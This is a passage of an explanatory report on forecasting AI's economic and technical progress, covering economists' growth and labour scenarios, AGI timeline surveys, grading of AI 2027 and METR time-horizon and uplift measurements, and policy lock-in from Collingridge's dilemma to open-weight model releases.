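| **Economic growth** | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| **Labour force participation** | 62.6% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |
| **Unemployment** | about 4% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| **Wealth owned by the richest 10%** | 71.2% | 73.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| **Median household income** | $80,610 | $91,864 | $95,142 | $100,000 | $93,175 |

The difference between 2.5% and 3.5% annual growth compounds over time. Karger and colleagues calculate that the economy would be 25% larger in 2050 in the rapid scenario than in the overall forecast. The typical household would also be better off, even as wealth became more concentrated than at any time since the late 1930s.

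Unemployment rises little because people who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed. The fall in participation is a better guide to how many people would stop working. Some of that fall would happen anyway as the population ages, so the study compares participation in the slow and rapid scenarios. The difference is 4.2 percentage points, or about 11 million of the 270 million Americans aged 16 and over. The study rounds this to 10 million lost jobs, but notes that the two scenarios could differ in other ways.

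These are economists' forecasts. The AI experts expected growth of 5.3% in the rapid scenario by 2050, and the median for both groups together was 4.0%. Reports on the same survey can therefore give different numbers for what "economists" and "experts" expect.

Even the AI experts' median growth forecast is far below the 30% a year that is possible in some growth models if AI can replace nearly all human labour. Such a low forecast is surprising for a world where AI researchers do years of work in days and robots can do almost any household job. The economists' main explanation was that new technologies take decades to spread. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and political conflict. But Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

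There is also great uncertainty around the medians. In the rapid scenario, the typical economist gave an 80% chance that growth around 2050 would be between 1% and 7%, and that participation would be between 45.5% and 61%. If participation fell to 45.5%, tens of millions of people would have left the workforce, and a government that had planned only for the median of 55% would be unprepared.

The overall growth forecast is close to the current rate partly because economists consider the rapid scenario unlikely and partly because they expect its effects to be modest. Their median growth forecasts for 2025 to 2029 were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3% in the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. Weighting these by the economists' average probabilities gives

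0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5%.

If rapid progress meant 10% growth, the same probabilities would give an overall forecast of about 3.4%. So an overall forecast alone doesn't show whether an economist doubts that AI will advance or doubts that it will matter.

### Forecasts of what policies would change

Survey respondents also estimated what six policies would do if the American government adopted each one by itself. The table gives the economists' median estimates for 2030, in percentage points. A range means the estimate differed between the overall forecast and the rapid scenario.

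| Policy | Yearly growth | Labour force participation |
|---|---|---|
| **Retraining**, worth up to $25,000 a year for displaced workers | +0.1 to +0.2 | +0.5 to +1 |
| **Unemployment insurance** paying 75% of a displaced worker's salary for up to 18 months | 0 | 0 |
| **Universal basic income** of $1,000 a month | 0 | −2 |
| **A "Manhattan Project" for AI**, with federal spending of 0.4% of GDP a year | +0.2 to +0.3 | 0 |
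| **A tax on the electricity** used by large AI operators | 0 | 0 |
| **A guaranteed job** paying at least $15 an hour | 0 | +1 to +2 |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the study, one extra percentage point of labor force participation would add about 2.76 million people to the workforce. Economists expected retraining to raise participation by that much in the rapid scenario, and 71.8% of them supported it. They expected a job guarantee to bring even more people into work, but only 13.7% of them supported it, compared with 57.1% of the public.

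Growth and participation aren't enough to determine which policy is best. A laid-off bookkeeper who receives 75% of her old salary may be much better off even if neither changes. This could be why 62.3% of economists supported better unemployment insurance despite expecting no effect on either. Several economists also doubted that retraining could keep up if AI learned new jobs faster than people did.

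The forecasts for the rapid scenario assume that rapid progress happens whatever the government does. They can help a minister decide how to protect workers in that future, but not how to make it more or less likely. For example, the survey had no question about whether a "Manhattan Project" would cause rapid progress.

### Why economists disagree

Two economists can disagree about AI's effect on growth because one expects faster progress in AI, or because they expect the same progress to have different effects. In 2025 Tom Cunningham argued that the first kind of disagreement was the main one. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how far they spread around their average. If Y is an outcome such as growth and S is the scenario,

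Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|S)] + Var(E[Y|S]).

The first term is the average variance within the scenarios. The second is the variance that comes from the scenarios having different average outcomes.

For example, suppose there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. Growth would then average 4%, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 2 points. Without rapid progress, growth would average 2%, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The variance within the scenarios is

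0.2 × 2² + 0.8 × 1² = 1.6.

Average growth across both is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4%, so the variance between them is

0.2 × (4 − 2.4)² + 0.8 × (2 − 2.4)² = 0.64.

The total variance is 2.24, and about 71% of it lies within the scenarios. Learning which scenario will happen would therefore remove less than a third of the variance, on average.

The study then split each part into each economist's own uncertainty and the disagreement between economists. These are the results for growth in the five years to 2030.

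| | Economists' own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| **Within scenarios** | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| **Between scenarios** | 4.9% | 0.3% |

By far the largest part of the variance comes from economists' own uncertainty about what would happen within a given scenario. Disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI progress accounts for 16.1%, and disagreement about the likelihood of rapid progress accounts for only 0.3%. For labour force participation in 2050, the corresponding figures are 39.7% and 0.2%. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists differ mainly over what capable AI would do to the economy rather than how soon it will arrive.

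The conclusion is plausible, but the method probably exaggerates the contrast. Respondents gave full ranges only for the rapid scenario and for their overall forecast, so the calculation treats slow and moderate progress as a single scenario. If one economist expects slow progress and another moderate progress, any resulting difference in their growth forecasts counts as disagreement about economics. Economists' probabilities for the slow scenario varied especially widely. The study also acknowledges that two people could imagine different levels of AI under the same label, though the written explanations suggest most respondents read the scenarios in broadly similar ways.

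The result also depends on economists expecting rapid progress to have modest effects. If rapid progress barely changes growth, its probability hardly affects a growth forecast. In the study's invented example, one forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects it to bring 8% growth, while the other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6%. Differences between the scenarios account for 89% of the variance in that example, and the forecasters disagree mostly about AI. If economists came to expect growth like that, their disagreements about how fast AI will advance would matter much more.

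Evidence that firms were reorganising around AI, or trying to and failing, would do more to settle the argument among economists than another impressive model, which for now would probably do little.

### Dates for AGI

In LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, experts and superforecasters forecast the arrival of AGI. This was defined as a commercially available system that could beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and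 a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

It would be easy to read this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. But the dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is about

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

The chance by 2039 is about 20%, and the overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. (These are approximations, because they combine medians from two separate questions.)

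Panelists also compared AI's impact by 2040 with that of earlier technologies. Experts gave a 35% chance that it would be like electricity's, a 24% chance that it would be like agriculture's and an 11% chance that it would be comparable to the rise of human beings. Among people who had answered the same question in the first wave, the experts' average forecast had risen by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Most people hadn't changed their forecasts much, but the changes were mostly towards a larger impact.

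Some well-known individuals expect much faster change. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder is around mid 2028, if no government slows AI down. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel instead expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid advance in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

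The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), a debate Patel published, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

Erdil expects the slowest progress of the three, but still much faster progress than the LEAP panel expects. Full automation is a more demanding milestone than LEAP's AGI, which leaves out physical work, yet Erdil's date for it is ten years earlier than the panel's median for AGI. Part of the gap may be due to timing, because the panel answered before this autumn's results in mathematics. It would be useful to know whether the panel has since revised its forecasts as much as Patel has. Kokotajlo's date can't be compared directly with the others, since an AI could replace every programmer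 at a company long before it could replace every accountant.

### How the same people can give dates decades apart

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, asking about *tasks* gave a median date of 2047, while asking about *occupations* gave 2116, 69 years later. Many people would expect the two dates to be close, since an occupation is largely a collection of tasks, although one of the LEAP researchers thinks it is reasonable to dispute this.

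AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to the two questions. This makes it harder to pick whichever date suits an argument. But anyone planning for a world without paid work should look at the occupation question separately, because an average of forecasts for two different events may not be a good forecast of either one.

The wording of a question can change forecasts even when the definition stays the same. Sarma and colleagues report that asking researchers about the same milestone in different ways shifts the estimated date by 10 to 15 years. Probabilities can shift far more. Bouchard cites a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute study of the risk of human extinction by 2100, in which the median answer was 5% when respondents had to give a percentage. When they had to give odds in the form "1 in X", with examples such as being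 struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

People find very small probabilities especially hard to express, so a forecast of rapid progress, which involves larger probabilities, is unlikely to be wrong by nearly that factor. Organisers can't tell from a single wording how much it affects the answers, but they can find out by giving randomly chosen halves of a panel different versions of a question.

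Forecasts also depend on who is asked. In LEAP's eighth wave, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2037. All three groups answered the same benchmark question, so the nine-year gap between superforecasters and the public reflects differences in what they know and believe.

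People who complete a survey can also differ from the rest of their group. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and only 147, or about 3%, finished a questionnaire that took eight hours on average. The economists who took part were younger, less often cited and more often European than those invited. Adjusting for experience and region made little difference to the main results, but it can't correct for traits that nobody measured. For example, people who think AI is overhyped may be less willing to spend a working day forecasting it. People who build an audience by talking about AI are an even less representative sample, though some of them may be right.

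### Combining forecasts without false precision

Averaging all these numbers would produce a precise answer to no particular question. A planner can do better by following a few steps.

1. Write down the event and the date that matter for the decision. A health ministry planning staff numbers for 2032 might care about AI that can read scans unsupervised, and much less about AGI.
2. Discard forecasts of other events, or convert them if possible. LEAP's median date of 2050, for example, becomes a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The vote shares from its first wave can't be converted at all.
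3. Group together sources that share people, questions or information, and don't count each one as fresh evidence.
4. Record the spread of individual answers as well as the median. AI Impacts recommends showing the range that contains the middle half of experts.
5. Turn the result into a range of rounded probabilities, and adjust it for important evidence that has appeared since the forecasts. Write down the size of the adjustment, so that other people can disagree with it.

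Two surveys together suggest a probability of roughly 10% to 25% that AI in 2030 will best match the rapid scenario. The group averages from Karger and colleagues run from about 13% to 18%, and the group medians from LEAP's February survey run from 15% to 23%. Because the surveys used nearly the same question, their agreement is only modest support for either.

This year's mathematical discoveries are a reason to raise the probability of the rapid scenario. But that scenario also requires extremely capable robots, and AI agents have recently done poorly at open-ended research. The planner might therefore raise the top of the range by ten points, to 35%, and leave the bottom at 10%. The size of that increase is a judgement, and another sensible person might add 20 points or none.

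A planner can still make a decision with a range this wide. If a £5 million training scheme would save £100 million in a rapid future and nothing otherwise, it is worth paying for whenever the chance of that future is above 5%. The whole range is above 5%, so the planner doesn't need a narrower estimate. If the scheme cost £20 million, the threshold would be 20%, which is in the middle of the range. The planner would then have a good reason to look for better evidence or a cheaper scheme.

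## Checking past forecasts against what happened

Forecasters' past accuracy matters to planners who rely on their probabilities. Some forecasts made between 2022 and early 2026 can now be checked, and they include both overestimates and underestimates.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p,

score = (1 − p)² if it happens, and p² if it doesn't.

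Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 90% to an event that happened scores 0.01, and someone who gave it 10% scores 0.81. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so a forecaster with an average above 0.25 would have done better by giving that answer to every question.

Forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21 if they answer 30%, which is better than the 0.30 they would expect from answering zero. A single score means little, because events with a 10% chance should still happen one time in ten.

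A dated scenario has no probabilities to score, but its pace can be measured:

pace = progress made ÷ progress predicted.

How accurate a forecast looks depends on the unit used to measure progress. Suppose a scenario has some ability growing from 1 to 16 in a year, and it actually reaches 8. It has gained 7 of the predicted 15 points, which is 47% of the predicted pace, but it has also completed three of the four predicted doublings, which is 75%. Doublings suit anything that grows exponentially, but a grader who chooses the unit after seeing the result can pick whichever one gives the grade they prefer.

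The pace of progress can also be used to make a rough update to a forecast date. At 65% of the predicted pace, an event that a scenario places 21 months ahead would take about 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65).

### Grades for *AI 2027*

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026). They estimated that quantitative measures had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

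| | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Best score on SWE-bench Verified** (fixing real software bugs), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| **Leading company's annualised revenue**, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| **Leading company worth $500 billion** | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| **Leader's advantage over other companies** | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months over American rivals |

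Progress on the benchmark fell especially far short of what was predicted. The best score was 72% when the scenario came out, and it rose by 2.5 points rather than the predicted 13, about 19% of the forecast pace.

The overall grade depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 were about computing power. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, while counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the category averages because they didn't want computing power to dominate the result. They had a conflict of interest in grading their own predictions, so it is mildly reassuring that they chose the method that gave the lower grade.

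The forecasters also had to decide which prediction to grade, because the time-horizon graph they originally published contained an error. Progress was 66% as fast as that graph showed, but 104% as fast as in a typical run of the underlying model that matched the scenario's dates. The 66% figure is a fairer grade for what readers saw in 2025, while the 104% figure is a better test of the model.

If the 65% pace continued, the takeoff that *AI 2027* places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved this estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

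The biggest argument was about research uplift. The blog Second Thoughts objected that uplift, which it considered the most important part of the forecast, got a grade of only 17%. Kokotajlo replied that the grade was low mostly because he and his co-authors had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research when they wrote the scenario.

Suppose forecasters estimated in early 2025 that uplift was 1.3 and predicted that it would reach 1.5 by the end of the year. They then discovered that it had started at 1.1 and reached 1.3. Uplift rose by 0.2, exactly as predicted, but measured from their original estimate of the starting point, it made no progress.

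Kokotajlo's explanation is convincing as an account of the grade, but it doesn't make the error harmless. If AI started further back than the authors thought, it has further to go before it can automate research. Lifland stressed that nobody can observe uplift directly, so both the prediction and the grade were educated guesses. (Lifland also described progress as 17% *slower* than predicted, which would be a pace of 83% and doesn't fit Kokotajlo's account.)

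In August the AI Futures Project raised its overall grade to roughly 70–90%. Some of this increase may come from dropping old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had done badly. It said its biggest error was predicting that public attention to AI would rise, since the survey it used had shown no increase. The scenario also has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026, which had not happened.

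FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reviewed the scenario after one year. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had contributed to the original timelines and was the most conservative participant, with a median forecast of 2032 for a superhuman coder. Its review still found "scarily close" parallels with events. In the scenario, an AI trained to write code also becomes a good hacker, and in April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities for much the same reason. Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to the model, much as OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself in the scenario.

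Other parallels are looser. In the scenario, officials sideline individual "AI safety sympathizers" in 2027. In reality, the American defence secretary designated all of Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026, and a judge blocked the designation. Someone looking for matches in a long story will usually find some, and FutureSearch acknowledged that it couldn't measure how many details were right. It moved its median by only one year, to 2031, which seems reasonable for this kind of evidence.

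### Forecasts that expected too little

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about threats to humanity, including some that could soon be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to four AI results that happened by July 2025. The last row applies the Brier score to those group probabilities.

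| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| **MATH** (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| **MMLU** (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| **QuALITY** (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| **Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad** | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average Brier score** | 0.82 | 0.58 |

Both groups scored much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. But the four questions aren't independent. All four errors came from language models improving faster than almost anyone expected.

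Across the 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. They expected too much progress in clean technology. Superforecasters thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. So general pessimism about technology doesn't explain why they underestimated AI.

Progress in mathematics again came sooner than forecasters expected. In 2025 the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to solve one. AI did so in September 2026. The forecast has a fairly good Brier score of 0.4² = 0.16, but the score doesn't reflect how early the event came. If the chance had been the same every year, 60% over 15 years would mean about 6% a year, so the typical expert probably thought AI was very unlikely to do this by autumn 2026.

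The same forecasters can overestimate one measure of AI progress and underestimate another. In a 2025 survey by the AI Digest, participants predicted that the best model would score 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that year, but it reached 81%. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

### How METR measures the time horizon

Ordinary benchmarks are hard to use for long-range forecasts because they stop at 100%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the time horizon, which has no such ceiling. It measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person rather than AI agents, which typically finish several times faster when they succeed.

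METR pays professionals to complete tasks against the clock, and averages the successful times. AI agents then try each task several times, and METR fits a curve to their results:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the AI's 50% time horizon, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%. To find the 80% horizon, set the probability to 0.8 and solve for t:

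t = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

With β = 1, an AI with a 12-hour horizon at 50% success would have a three-hour horizon at 80%. The real curves are often flatter. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of just over an hour.

The best 50% horizon rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to about 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months. Since log₂ 180 is about 7.5, the horizon doubled 7.5 times, or once every

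23 ÷ 7.5 ≈ 3.1 months.

This estimate uses only two data points, but METR (2026) got almost the same doubling time, 89 days, from all the models it had measured since the start of 2024. The horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, so progress on this measure has sped up.

Even people who follow the trend closely have underestimated it. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. By March, Cotra thought this forecast was much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). LEAP's experts predicted a horizon of 3.4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that METR had measured Claude Mythos Preview at three hours and six minutes before that survey closed.

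### How far to trust the trend

The 12-hour figure is very imprecise. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Repeating the calculation with those two values gives doubling times of 3.6 and 2.3 months, so the trend is much more certain than the latest measurement. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by accounting for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

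METR's tests have also become too easy. In January, only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. A few tasks can therefore change the result a lot. When METR (2026) excluded the tasks it had made public, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

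Some doublings may also be easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking a person two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nearly three of the 7.5 doublings since March 2024 fell within this easy stretch, but the easy stretch doesn't explain most of the speed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 with a horizon of about an hour, and reaching 12 hours a year later still required doubling about every 3.3 months.

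In November 2026 METR released a new version with much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, so AI has reached roughly the top of Cotra's January range, though the new tasks make the comparison inexact.

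The most serious limitation is that METR's time-horizon tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The people METR times are also new to each task, and an experienced employee might finish much sooner. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean AI can do a day and a half of somebody's job.

The November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, included tasks that require judgement, and AI did much worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

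*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend in METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations of the chart gave horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The pace in *AI 2027* implied horizons more than 100 times as long. Naam also finds that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations.

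These numbers are strong evidence against treating a one-week time horizon as the ability to do a week of ordinary research. They don't show that METR measured its own tasks badly, because they compare estimates for tidy test problems with results from messy real work. If the gap between the two keeps growing, forecasts that use the time horizon to predict when research will be automated will probably prove too early.

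### Measuring uplift

Uplift studies measure more directly whether AI makes people faster. In METR's first trial, experienced open-source developers worked on tasks that were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI tools from early 2025. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports a 19% slowdown. If a task takes 1.19 times as long, the uplift is 1 ÷ 1.19, or about 0.84.

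That result applies to skilled people working with tools that are now nearly two years old. A later METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thinks this is too low, because the developers who found AI most useful were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it.

Surveys give much higher numbers. Anthropic's technical staff reported a median coding uplift of 2 around the start of 2026, and an average of 4 in April. People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, so the true values are probably lower. But unless staff have been exaggerating more and more, a rise from 1.25 to 4 in seven months suggests that AI has become considerably more useful to them.

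Research as a whole speeds up less than coding does. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time, making coding four times faster makes the whole job only 1.6 times faster.

The most ambitious attempt to measure the effect on AI progress as a whole is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks with the company, interviewing employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

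This doesn't mean that research uplift is 2. If the old speed was 1 and the new speed is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase. Without AI the speed would be about 1.2, so AI multiplies it by

2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers the doubling several months ahead of *AI 2027*, where uplift reaches 1.9 at the end of 2026. A value of 1.7 would be closer to on schedule. But the *AI 2027* figure counts only gains from better algorithms, while METR's counts gains from every source, including more chips. If AI mainly improved the algorithms, it must have sped up algorithmic work by more than 1.7 times, and Mowshowitz could be right.

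The evidence isn't good enough to settle this. METR's main estimate comes from benchmark scores, and including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

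### Why early scores cannot validate a takeoff forecast

Most forecasts of what AI could do in mathematics and on exam-style tests predicted progress later than it came. *AI 2027* expected uplift, public attention and the Chinese government's response too early, and these all depend on people as well as on models. There are exceptions to this pattern, since it overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and slightly underestimated revenue. Its overall error was much smaller than the superforecasters' error on AI benchmarks, so a planner has reason to take its near-term forecasts seriously.

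A good record on short-term questions is a weaker reason to believe forecasters about takeoff than about other short-term questions. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Continuing a trend is a good way to predict next year's benchmark scores, but the disagreement about takeoff is over whether AI research will break from its past trend.

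Rival views also make similar predictions until AI is close to automating research. Suppose a planner gives a fast takeoff a 30% chance. If one is coming, there is an 80% chance that progress by 2026 will look roughly as it does now, and if not, there is a 60% chance. After seeing that progress, the planner should believe in a fast takeoff with a probability of

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 36%.

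Two years of largely successful predictions have moved the estimate by six points. Evidence that is much more likely under one view than the other would move it much more. A good example would be a sustained rise in measured research uplift, including on work that needs judgement. Lifland expects some evidence of this kind before strong AGI, but worries that people won't change their minds because it will need careful interpretation.

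The most contentious step in *AI 2027* is the jump from a fourfold to a fiftyfold speed-up in algorithmic progress between March and September 2027. None of the predictions graded so far covers that period.

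## How decisions made now limit or preserve later choices

The clearest evidence about takeoff may arrive only when AI is close to automating research, and by then governments may have fewer ways to respond. In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

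Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee smog or the effects of leaded petrol. Today these problems are well known, but cities, jobs and supply chains depend on cars. People who benefit from a technology also organise to protect it and obstruct later attempts to control it, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*.

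Collingridge thought that better forecasting could not solve the problem, so he recommended decisions that are easy to correct. Such decisions let people discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and then undo the damage at little expense. Genus and Stirling give the example of relying on many small production units instead of a few huge ones, which leaves more ways to change course.

Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that without some ability to predict, nobody can tell how much of it is worth buying. In 1908 nobody could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution. The mistakes that a flexible system guards against might also turn out to be trivial. But Croy thinks people are rarely as ignorant as the dilemma implies. In 1990, for instance, the effects of electric cars were much easier to predict than those of cars had been in 1908.

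In 2026, governments already have good evidence that AI helps hackers, so they don't have to choose between acting blindly and acting too late on that risk. They still face a severe form of that dilemma with superintelligence, because they know far less about what it would do.

### How an early lead becomes permanent

Lock-in is a situation that has become very hard or impossible to reverse. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, by the economist Brian Arthur (1983), presents a simple model of how it happens even when everyone makes sensible choices. In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Customers arrive one at a time in random order, choose a technology and keep it. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

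Suppose A and B are AI systems for office work, and the customers are hospitals and banks. Before anyone has adopted either system, a hospital values A at 10 and B at 7, while a bank values A at 7 and B at 10. Each new customer raises a system's value to the next one by 1, because developers write more tools for it and more job applicants know how to use it. If n_A and n_B are the numbers of customers so far, a bank will choose A when

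7 + n_A > 10 + n_B,

which means when A is at least four customers ahead.

| Customers of A | Customers of B | A's value to a bank | B's value to a bank | Subsidy needed for the bank to choose B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7 | 10 | None |
| 4 | 2 | 11 | 12 | None |
| 6 | 2 | 13 | 12 | More than 1 |
| 16 | 2 | 23 | 12 | More than 11 |
| 26 | 2 | 33 | 12 | More than 21 |

Once A is four customers ahead, banks and hospitals both choose it, so B never gets another customer. At the start, each system has a 50% chance of winning, and the market locks in after 16 customers on average. If A gets two customers ahead, its chance rises to 75%. A government could guarantee A this two-customer lead by subsidising the first two customers, at a total cost of little more than 5. If it instead decided after 28 customers that it wanted B, it would have to pay more than 21 to win over the next bank alone.

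Nobody can predict the winner from the customers' preferences, and the better system may lose. Arthur gives the example of the QWERTY keyboard, which Christopher Sholes designed in the 1870s to stop typewriter keys from jamming. Typists learned it, employers bought it, and it survived long after the jamming problem had gone. (Economists have since disputed how much better the alternatives were.)

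In the model, customers never switch. Many AI customers can switch to a rival's model in an afternoon, and American companies were still within about two months of each other at the end of 2025, so no model has locked in the market. Arthur also notes that both technologies can survive if extra users eventually stop adding value. Lock-in is more likely where switching is expensive, as when a hospital has rebuilt its records system around one company's agents.

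### Releases that nobody can recall

Publishing a model's weights is one of the few decisions in AI that a developer cannot undo. A company that offers a model through its own servers can withdraw it or add safeguards. Once other people have downloaded the weights, they can copy and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall it.

In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another committee examined how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. Investigators obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that these companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

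The committee compares this with the spread of network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but phone companies, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. AI models could be harder to trace than network equipment, because a developer can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from.

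The comparison probably exaggerates the difficulty for a single company. The House Homeland Security Committee says replacing a model can take months of work, but that is much easier than rebuilding a phone network. Removing Chinese models from the whole economy would take longer, mainly because many companies might not know they were using them.

Open weights also protect users from losing access to a model they already use. The committee reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company that already has the weights could keep using them, although it might not get the next version. In June, by contrast, Anthropic's customers lost access to two American models almost immediately when the US government intervened.

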